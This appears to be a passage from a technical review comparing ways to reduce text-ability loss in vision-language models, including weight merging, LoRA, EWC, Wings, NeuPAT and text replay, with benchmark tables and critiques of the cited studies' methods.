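The simplest merge discards the entire task vector and puts the original language model back behind the VLM's image encoder and connector. Text-only answers then match the starting LLM's exactly. Yu and Ananiadou call this a hard merge and tested it on LLaVA-style VLMs built from Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B. The average score over six image tests fell from 64.8 to 48.6 for Llama 3 and from 63.1 to 32.5 for Mistral.

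Merging the original weights back weakens the model's vision abilities because visual instruction tuning changed the connector and the language model together. The original language model was never trained on the vectors that the final connector produces, so it lacks whatever the tuned model learned about using them.

It also never learned the answer formats that the image tests require. After the hard merge, Mistral scored 61.2 on the English version of MMBench, down from 78.8, but 3.4 on GQA, a set of short-answer questions about photographs, and zero on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score well above zero. Yu and Ananiadou's examples of failed replies include a refusal to choose because the model could not see the image, and an answer that was not among the options. Part of the drop in visual scores is therefore a loss of answer format, much like the loss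 that image training causes in text.

### Moving a small way back

Ratzlaff and colleagues merged Mistral-7B into the Mistral version of LLaVA-1.6, one of the models whose text losses they had measured. They started from the VLM and moved towards the LLM:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} + \beta\,\mathrm{trim}(\theta_0 - \theta_{\text{VLM}})$$

$\beta$ is the weight given to the original model. The paper's formula has the opposite sign, which would push the VLM further from Mistral. But the merged models approached Mistral's scores as $\beta$ rose, so the experiments probably used the sign above. The text average below is calculated from the paper's eight tests.

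| Weight on the original LLM, $\beta$ | Text average | GSM8K | GQA | MMBench | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unmerged VLM) | 56.0 | 32.8 | 55.1 | 40.6 | 1,511 |
| 0.05 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 62.7 | 66.3 | 1,490 |
| 0.1 | 59.3 | 43.1 | 59.8 | 62.9 | 1,421 |
| 0.5 | 58.8 | 40.8 | 14.1 | 46.3 | 1,080 |
| 0.9 | 58.6 | 38.9 | 0.0 | 37.2 | 952 |
| Mistral-7B alone | 58.5 | 39.5 | | | |

With $\beta = 0.1$, Ratzlaff and colleagues recovered 132% of the average text loss. This exceeds 100% partly because the merged model kept the VLM's gain on CommonsenseQA. On the other seven tests combined, they recovered 97%. Three of the five image scores also rose, but both parts of MME fell. With $\beta = 0.5$, the model could hardly answer GQA questions.

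This recovery is surprisingly large for such a small step. Under the curvature approximation used earlier to explain forgetting, moving a fraction $\beta$ of the way back leaves $(1-\beta)^2$ of the added text loss. A step of 0.1 should therefore remove only 19% of it, and less after trimming. Accuracy can recover faster than the loss because a slight shift in probabilities changes the answers to questions where two options were nearly tied. The recovery is consistent with a VLM that kept most of its text skill but whose output had shifted.

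The jump on MMBench, from 40.6 to 66.3 with a 5% step, also seems to come more from fixing the answer format than from better vision. A VLM that already answers in the right format would probably gain less.

Merging improved the Vicuna version's maths less. Its GSM8K score rose from 16.8 to 17.7 with $\beta = 0.1$, closing 28% of the gap to Vicuna's 20.1. A smaller $\beta$ of 0.05 improved all five of its image scores.

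### Keeping the neurons that changed most

Yu and Ananiadou start from the idea that visual skill lies in the few neurons that changed most during image training, while many small changes scattered across the network add up to language forgetting. Their method, Neuron-Fusion, has three steps:

1. **Locate.** Add up the absolute changes to each neuron's weights, and select the neurons with the highest totals.
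2. **Suppress.** Apply an existing rule, such as TIES, to shrink or prune the changes across the whole network.
3. **Restore.** Bring back the selected neurons' changes, either by copying the tuned values or by enlarging the changes that survived.

Suppose a selected neuron has three weights that changed by 0.40, −0.10 and 0.10, a total absolute change of 0.60, and pruning leaves only the 0.40 change. Copying restores all three changes. Enlarging multiplies the remaining change by 0.60/0.40, which raises it to 0.60 and restores the original total.

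Neuron-Fusion was compared with five other merging methods on seven text tests and six image tests. The table below shows the results for Llama 3. In both Neuron-Fusion rows, the method uses copying.

| Language model | Text average | Image average | GSM8K | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmerged VLM | 57.1 | 64.8 | 55.2 | 66.0 |
| Original Llama 3 put back | 62.9 | 48.6 | 75.6 | 37.2 |
| Plain scaling | 61.4 | 63.9 | 66.2 | 59.8 |
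| TIES | 62.4 | 62.2 | 70.8 | 56.4 |
| Breadcrumbs | 60.2 | 64.6 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| DARE | 56.9 | 64.9 | 54.2 | 66.4 |
| DELLA | 55.6 | 64.1 | 51.6 | 65.6 |
| Neuron-Fusion with plain scaling | 61.9 | 63.9 | 67.6 | 58.2 |
| Neuron-Fusion with Breadcrumbs | 62.0 | 63.5 | 70.8 | 59.2 |

Neuron-Fusion with plain scaling recovered 82% of the average text loss, compared with 74% for plain scaling alone, and both lowered image results by 0.9 points. When Yu and Ananiadou averaged the text and image results into one score, Neuron-Fusion led the best existing method by 0.25 points for Llama 3 and 0.19 for Mistral. Differences this small could easily be noise, since every test score is a multiple of 0.2, which would fit samples of 500 questions per test. DARE barely changed the text average, as expected from the formula above.

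Results also varied more than the averages suggest. The first Neuron-Fusion model regained 61% of the GSM8K loss but lost 7.8 points on GQA. For Mistral, whose average text loss was only 1.5 points, the same version scored slightly higher than the original model on GSM8K.

Yu and Ananiadou's best evidence that changes in the most-changed neurons matter for the visual task comes from ScienceQA. Accuracy was zero after the hard merge, 7% after suppression, and 52.6% after they restored 30% of the neurons. However, plain scaling scored above 55% on ScienceQA for both language models without selecting any neurons, so the pruning step had removed much of what the last step restores.

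Ratzlaff and colleagues chose weights on nearly the opposite theory. They supposed that the weights that changed most were critical for language and that image training had damaged them, so they moved those weights back toward their original values and kept the small changes. Both teams report success. The simplest explanation is that most of the benefit comes from moving weights part of the way back, and that the choice of weights matters much less.

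### Merging only the late attention weights

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use merging in *PlaM* mainly to improve answers about images. They argue that image training weakens the language model's reasoning, and that the weakened model then attends to the wrong parts of an image.

To decide where to merge, they hid the image tokens from all layers after a chosen point. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, hiding them from layer 9 onwards lowered the English MMBench score from 64.0 to 41.2, while hiding them from layer 13 onwards lowered it only to 63.5. On GQA, the model kept benefiting from the image until about layer 26. PlaM leaves the early and middle layers as they are and merges only the attention matrices in the late layers, where further access to the image adds little:

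$$W_{\text{merged}} = \lambda_1 W_{\text{LLM}} + \lambda_2 W_{\text{VLM}}$$

The image encoder, the connector and all the feed-forward weights stay unchanged. Wang and colleagues tested PlaM on five VLMs and nine image benchmarks, and reported a gain in every case. The gains ranged from 0.6 to 2.1 points on MMMU and from 0.04 to 0.4 on GQA. The largest gain in accuracy was 4.6 points, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on RealWorldQA, which tests spatial understanding of everyday scenes. In the same model, the share of late-layer attention on the image while processing the question also rose from about 0.1 to 0.3.

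These gains are hard to interpret because each comes from the best combination of $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and first merged layer, picked separately for each model and benchmark. The search includes $\lambda_1 = 0$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, which leaves the VLM unchanged, so the selected setting can never score below the unmerged model. The comparison versions that merged early, middle or all layers often scored below it, so their settings cannot have been searched in the same way. On MMMU's 900 questions, a gain of 1.2 points is 11 extra correct answers, and the best of a hundred or more settings could reach that by luck. A fairer test would choose one setting per model on separate questions.

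In 29 of the 45 chosen settings, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ also don't add up to one, so the merge rescales the attention weights as well as mixing them. In LLaVA-1.5, which has no per-head normalisation, larger query and key matrices make attention more concentrated even if the merge adds nothing from the original LLM.

Wang and colleagues ran no text-only tests, so PlaM's effect on language forgetting is unknown. Their unmerged LLaVA-1.5 scored 64.0 on MMBench, whereas Ratzlaff and colleagues had earlier measured 50.2 for the same model and 62.6 after a 5% merge. The apparent 12-point gain therefore probably came more from a low baseline score than from merging.

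### Seven settings that did not restore instruction following

Choi and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. They merged Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL with their text-only reference models in seven ways:

- a mix of 95% VLM and 5% LLM
- an equal average of the two
- task arithmetic at full strength
- Task Singular Vectors and STAR, which split the changes to each weight matrix into separate directions before merging
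- TIES, keeping 20% of the changes
- DARE, dropping 90% of them

None of the merging methods restored the IFEval score of Qwen2.5-VL, the more vulnerable of the two models. The 5% mix and the equal average did little further damage. Full-strength task arithmetic and the two methods based on directions lowered the score by tens of points, and TIES and DARE did the most harm in both VLMs. The pattern was the same on EQ-Bench, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond.

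### Why the results conflict

The choice of tests explains only part of the disagreement. Neither Ratzlaff and colleagues nor Yu and Ananiadou used IFEval, and most of their text tests were multiple-choice. But both recovered much of the loss on GSM8K, while Choi and colleagues did not. The prompts could matter, because the two earlier studies included eight worked examples, which show the model how to present its answer, and Choi and colleagues included none. Merging may have restored the arithmetic in all three studies but not the tendency to put the answer where the grader checks for it. Running GSM8K on the merged Qwen2.5-VL with and without examples would test this.

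Merge strength can't explain the results of the mild mixes. A 5% merge was enough to restore LLaVA-1.6's GSM8K score to Mistral's level, and Choi and colleagues tried the same proportion. Averaging the two sets of weights equally kept LLaVA at Mistral's level on text but ruined its vision. Equal averaging did not restore the lost text ability in Qwen2.5-VL.

This leaves the models as the most likely cause. The LLaVA models had a short round of training from a public checkpoint, so their task vectors contain little besides image training. Qwen2.5-VL may not have started from the text-only model used as its reference. If it didn't, its task vector also includes any differences between the two models from before image training, and subtracting part of it would not move the VLM back toward its own earlier weights. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible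 Multimodal Models* (2025) similarly notes that Aya Vision, a VLM whose developers used merging to protect its text skills, was better suited to merging because they had built it on their own best text-only checkpoint.

The size of the task vector probably matters too. In the earlier test, random noise as large as Qwen2.5-VL's weight changes ruined the text-only model's instruction following. If Choi and colleagues applied DARE to those changes at full strength, it would have added about three times as much noise, so one would expect a collapse. DARE did almost no harm to Yu and Ananiadou's Llama 3 model, which suggests that its weights had changed much less.

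The failure of full-strength task arithmetic is harder to explain. With only two models, a strength of 1 gives back either the VLM or the reference LLM, depending on where the merge starts, and neither scores tens of points below the VLM, as the merged model did. Choi and colleagues list the strength but not the starting point. They may have measured both models' changes from a common ancestor, such as Qwen2.5 before instruction tuning, and added them. Any change the models shared would then count twice. A weight of 0 in the ancestor, 1.0 in the LLM and 1.2 in the VLM would become 2.2. This would also help explain the damage from TIES, which would have discarded most of the changes that taught the model to follow instructions. If so, the five stronger settings are weak evidence about merging a VLM with its starting LLM, and the meaningful evidence against it comes from the two mild mixes.

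Using a single merging coefficient for the whole network may also be too crude. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) studied robot-control models, which lose language ability when developers train them from VLMs. Merges with one coefficient scored between 8 and 10 on a measure of caption quality. Learning a separate coefficient for each layer raised the score to 28.1 but almost destroyed the model's ability to control a robot. More fine-grained coefficients raised it to 29.5 and preserved that ability. However, learning the coefficients takes some training, and merging is appealing partly because it usually needs none.

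Two experiments that need little compute would narrow down the disagreement. The first is to run IFEval on the Mistral version of LLaVA-1.6 after a 5 or 10% merge. Choi and colleagues measured an IFEval loss of 10.9 points in this model, and Ratzlaff and colleagues used merging to repair its losses on other tests, but nobody in these studies ran IFEval on the merged version. If merging restored the score, strict format tests would not explain the disagreement. The second is to run IFEval on Qwen2.5-VL-7B after a PlaM merge, which puts back part of the original query and key matrices in the late layers, where Choi and colleagues measure attention sinks. If damage to those matrices causes the loss, instruction following should improve.

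## How the methods compare under the same training recipe

Recovery rates from different papers don't show which remedy works best, because the starting LLMs, training data and tests all differ. A fairer comparison runs several remedies on one starting LLM with the same data. The two broadest such comparisons come from Srivastava and colleagues and Jin and colleagues. In the newer one, NeuPAT kept the most text ability and did not reduce image performance. However, more than half of its lead comes from two tests, and the comparison includes neither text replay nor IFEval.

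### One round of image training

Srivastava and colleagues tried three remedies on Pythia-160M: LoRA, soft targets, and mSGM, which combines the other two. Each model had one round of training on the full LLaVA-1.5 mixture. The text scores below are harmonic means over five tests, and the last two columns average the same four image tests in different ways.

| Method | Text score | Retention ratio | Recovery rate | Images, harmonic mean | Images, ordinary average |
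|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Pythia-160M | 32.6 | | | | |
| Vanilla tuning | 24.8 | 76% | | 5.3 | 14.7 |
| LoRA | 30.9 | 95% | 78% | 2.4 | 12.4 |
| mSGM | 29.9 | 92% | 66% | 3.4 | 12.5 |
| Soft targets | 29.8 | 91% | 64% | 10.6 | 17.8 |

Soft targets look like the best choice here. They scored 1.1 points lower than LoRA on text but 5.3 points higher on the ordinary image average. Srivastava and colleagues' figures show slightly less forgetting with mSGM than with soft targets, and clearly less with LoRA, although they say soft targets cause the least.

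LoRA's result also depends heavily on its settings. The researchers tried six, and with two of them the model learned almost nothing about images, with accuracy below 0.3% on every image test. They chose the settings for LoRA and soft targets using the same tests that appear in the results, so both methods may look better than they would on new tests.

None of these runs used rehearsal, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into later training. The only earlier task was the language model's original text training, and model developers usually can't get that data.

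### Visual tasks one after another

The rehearsal results come from the experiment described earlier, in which Pythia-410M was trained on four groups of the LLaVA-1.5 data in turn. Rehearsal replayed 1% of each earlier group, which would include only about 400 text-only conversations. The table shows the results after training on the last group.

| Method | Language forgetting | Images, harmonic mean | Images, ordinary average |
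|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla tuning | 7.70 | 0.5 | 18.4 |
| Soft targets | 10.90 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| LoRA | 4.36 | 9.6 | |
| mSGM | 6.32 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| 1% rehearsal | 7.65 | 3.6 | 9.8 |
| mSGM with 1% rehearsal | 2.77 | 10.2 | 18.9 |

(The paper gives no individual image scores for LoRA, so its ordinary average is unknown.)

mSGM with rehearsal did best on both text and images. Rehearsal alone barely changed the final loss of language ability, which is unsurprising given how little text it replayed. Soft targets, the most attractive option in the first experiment, did worst on text here and almost destroyed the model's image skills.

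The combination's lead on image tasks depends on the type of average. Its ordinary average is close to vanilla tuning's, but its harmonic mean is about 20 times as high. The vanilla model answered nothing correctly on RefCOCO, a test of locating objects from a description, so its harmonic mean should be zero. Replacing the RefCOCO score of zero with 0.1 gives the reported harmonic mean of 0.48.

The combination hardly learned to locate objects either, getting 44 of 1,024 answers right. Its more useful advantage was in reading text in pictures, where it scored 13.9% on one version of TextVQA, against the vanilla model's 3.9%. On general questions about photographs, the vanilla model still scored higher, 46.8% to 39.7%.

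The order of the groups also matters. In two other orders, vanilla tuning ended with language forgetting of 26.6 and 18.2, compared with 4.7 and 5.1 for mSGM with rehearsal. mSGM with rehearsal therefore still protected language ability, but image scores dropped, and both methods finished with harmonic means below 0.5.

### Seven remedies on Qwen3-4B

Jin and colleagues compared more methods on a much stronger language model, Qwen3-4B. They trained it on LLaVA-NeXT-780K with vanilla tuning and with four remedies that act during training: LoRA, EWC, Wings and their own NeuPAT. They also tested three ways of merging the original weights back in after training: one they call TIES, which follows Ratzlaff and colleagues; Locate-then-Merge, from Yu and Ananiadou; and PlaM, from Wang and colleagues.

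The text average covers 11 tests and the image average covers five. The retention ratios are ratios of averages.

| Method | Text average | Image average | Retention ratio | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 48.99 | | | |
| Vanilla tuning | 43.92 | 60.98 | 89.7% | |
| LoRA | 45.82 | 58.07 | 93.5% | 37% |
| EWC | 46.27 | 57.51 | 94.4% | 46% |
| Wings | 46.22 | 62.17 | 94.3% | 45% |
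| TIES | 45.07 | 60.91 | 92.0% | 23% |
| Locate-then-Merge | 45.23 | 60.98 | 92.3% | 26% |
| PlaM | 44.61 | 61.02 | 91.1% | 14% |
| NeuPAT | 49.06 | 61.05 | 100.1% | 101% |

NeuPAT has the best text average and Wings has the best image average. Every other method scores lower on both averages than at least one of these two. EWC is almost tied with Wings on text but 4.7 points behind it on images, so it would be hard to justify choosing EWC on these results.

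The three merging methods raised the text average with little effect on image scores, but most of the gain came from two tests. DROP and LogiQA2 account for nearly all of PlaM's net gain and more than half of the gain from each of the other two methods. All three methods recovered at least 85% of the loss on those tests. On MATH-500, the best of them recovered only one of the 14.2 points that vanilla tuning had lost.

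### The ranking without BBH and bAbI

BBH and bAbI strongly influence the text averages. On bAbI, NeuPAT scored 10.7, while every other tuned or merged model stayed below 3. BBH scores ranged from 36.4 with PlaM to 53.9 with NeuPAT. LoRA, Wings and NeuPAT scored above the original model's 47.8 on BBH, so part of the apparent recovery in their text averages is a gain over the original model on that one test.

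The next table leaves out BBH and bAbI, then also leaves out DROP, whose score changes a lot between similar versions of NeuPAT.

| Method | Average of 9 tests | Recovery rate | Average of 8 tests, also without DROP | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 53.1 | | 57.8 | |
| Vanilla tuning | 49.3 | | 54.2 | |
| LoRA | 50.3 | 27% | 55.2 | 27% |
| EWC | 51.5 | 59% | 56.4 | 60% |
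| Wings | 50.4 | 31% | 55.4 | 33% |
| TIES | 50.5 | 32% | 55.0 | 21% |
| Locate-then-Merge | 50.4 | 29% | 54.9 | 19% |
| PlaM | 50.2 | 24% | 54.6 | 12% |
| NeuPAT | 52.8 | 92% | 57.4 | 89% |

NeuPAT ranks first and EWC second on both the full set of 11 tests and the set of nine. But NeuPAT's lead over EWC shrinks from 2.8 points on all 11 tests to 1.3 on the nine, where NeuPAT no longer matches the original model. The other five methods are within about 0.3 points of each other on the nine tests. TIES rises from sixth place on all 11 tests to third on the nine, then falls to fifth when DROP is also left out. Each method was trained only once, so the order of those five is weak evidence of which is better.

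Removing text tests doesn't change the image averages, so Wings and NeuPAT are still the only two methods that no other method beats on both text and images.

### The trade-off between text and image scores

A method's place in the table depends on its settings as well as its design. The next table lists the four tested values of NeuPAT's threshold between rows for two other models from the same experiments.

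| Version | Text average | Image average |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons frozen | 49.48 | 58.61 |
| NeuPAT, 90% threshold | 49.08 | 59.89 |
| NeuPAT, 80% threshold (main results) | 49.06 | 61.05 |
| NeuPAT, 70% threshold | 48.64 | 61.27 |
| NeuPAT, 60% threshold | 47.80 | 61.59 |
| Wings | 46.22 | 62.17 |

Raising the threshold from 60% to 80% adds 1.3 points on text and lowers the image score by 0.5. Raising it further, to 90%, lowers the image score by another 1.2 points and adds almost nothing on text. Someone building a model to answer questions about photographs might reasonably prefer Wings or the 60% threshold, while 80% suits a model that handles both text-only and image prompts.

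Freezing all the neurons beats both LoRA and EWC on both averages, even though it doesn't require measuring which weights matter. Either LoRA and EWC work poorly on this model, or Jin and colleagues ran them with poor settings.

### Whether the other methods had a fair chance

Researchers usually know their own method best and spend more effort on it. Of the ten NeuPAT settings that Jin and colleagues report, their default has the highest average on the nine tests above. The other settings average about half a point lower, but even the worst scores 51.8, slightly above EWC's 51.5. On all 11 tests, every NeuPAT setting beats every other remedy by at least 1.5 points. A lucky choice of setting can therefore explain part of NeuPAT's lead but not all of it.

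Jin and colleagues tuned the other methods less. For EWC, they tried four penalty strengths, each ten times the last, which could easily miss a better balance. They report only one LoRA setting, although the Pythia results show how much LoRA depends on its settings. For Wings and the merging methods, they followed the original papers' recommendations, which may not suit a different language model.

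The merges look especially mild. When Yu and Ananiadou applied TIES to a VLM built from Llama 3, it recovered 92% of the average text loss and lowered the image average by 2.6 points. On Qwen3-4B, TIES recovered 23% and lowered the image average by less than 0.1 points. The tests and models differ, but we would expect this pattern if the Qwen3-4B merge restored too little of the original model. Stronger merges could be tested without any training. PlaM is at a further disadvantage because Wang and colleagues designed and tuned it for image tests.

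Wings also did much better in the original tests by Zhang and colleagues, where it recovered 116% of the average loss. That doesn't prove that the later reproduction was poor. Wings was already weak in maths in the original tests, and it was again on Qwen3-4B, where it scored 79.9 on GSM8K, compared with 83.5 for vanilla tuning. The average therefore depends on how much maths the tests contain.

LoRA can be checked more widely because it appears in four same-recipe comparisons. The table shows its recovery rate on text and its effect on the ordinary image average, both relative to full tuning on the same data.

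| Starting LLM | Study | Recovery rate, text | Change in image average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Srivastava and colleagues | 78% | −2.3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Zhang and colleagues | 68% | −3.4 |
| BlueLM-3B | Lu and colleagues | about 70% | −5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Lu and colleagues | Worse than full tuning | −6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Jin and colleagues | 37% | −2.9 |

(For the two models from Lu and colleagues, the text figures are those with LoRA left on.)

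The loss on images is 2 to 6 points every time, but the benefit for text is inconsistent. LoRA's weak result on Qwen3-4B therefore doesn't look like an isolated tuning failure, although better settings might still have helped.

### What the Qwen3-4B comparison leaves out

The most serious gap in these comparisons is text replay, the remedy that developers of released VLMs use most. Lu and colleagues did include it when they compared methods on BlueLM-3B, where two million extra text examples recovered only a fifth of the average text loss. Full tuning averaged 66.2 on images with or without the extra text, compared with 65.5 for GenieBlue and 63.9 for CogVLM-style image weights in a quarter of the layers.

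The average text loss doesn't show the large differences between tests. The extra text restored 58% of the loss on MATH, but only 19% on GSM8K and 1% on MMLU. About 830,000 of the added examples were maths problems, which probably explains the gain on MATH, but not why the gain on GSM8K was so much smaller. NeuPAT recovered 42% of the loss on MATH-500. The 58% and 42% figures come from different models, so they can't show which method is better, but replay did well enough that comparisons should include it, especially for maths.

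The Qwen3-4B comparison also doesn't include IFEval scores or any test of open conversation. A method could therefore rank first even if the model it produces fails to follow instructions such as word limits.

The models are also small. The full ranking of methods comes from one model with 4 billion weights. Jin and colleagues tested NeuPAT on five other language models, with up to 14 billion weights, but compared it only with vanilla tuning. The broad comparison by Srivastava and colleagues used models with fewer than half a billion weights. These learned so little about images that their image rankings may not apply to models a developer would release.

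### What each method costs

The methods also make different demands on a developer. The table compares them with vanilla tuning.

| Method | Extra data | Extra work in training | Extra cost in use | Use of the starting LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text replay | Text instructions, possibly millions | More tokens, unless text replaces images | None | Starting point only |
| Soft targets | None | Almost none | None | Starting point only |
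| LoRA | None | None; fewer weights to train | None once merged into the weights | Frozen during training |
| EWC | About 2,000 text examples | Measuring and storing each weight's importance | None | Copy of its weights during training |
| NeuPAT | About 2,000 text and 2,000 image examples | Scoring the neurons once | None | Copy of the shared neurons during training |
| Wings | None in the main test | Training the added modules | Added modules in every layer | Starting point only |
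| GenieBlue | None | None; fewer weights to train | Storing and switching layers | Kept permanently |
| Merging | Test questions for choosing the strength | None | None | Its weights after training |

EWC stores the original value and importance of every weight, which takes 16 GB of memory for a model with 4 billion weights at two bytes per number. NeuPAT's penalty needs original values only for the shared neurons, which are about 45% of the total.

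Finding good settings can take more compute than applying the method. Testing four penalty strengths for EWC took four full training runs, whereas trying another merge only requires rerunning the tests. For scale, the basic version of Wings took about 1.5 days to train on eight A100 GPUs, or nearly 300 GPU-hours, and a version with more training data took about six days. The Pythia study included more than 170 experiments, averaging about 20 hours each on four GPUs.

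Architectural methods require extra memory whenever the model runs. A full set of separate image weights, as in CogVLM, doubles the memory that the language model needs. Lu and colleagues rejected this design for phones, and GenieBlue uses less extra memory by copying only some of the weights. A company with large servers may care less about memory than about the guarantee that text answers will stay the same.

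Someone who downloads a finished VLM can't apply NeuPAT, EWC or Wings as tested here without repeating the image training. They can use merging immediately, but only if the developer has published the exact starting LLM. If that LLM isn't available, the main option left is further training on text, which requires data and compute.
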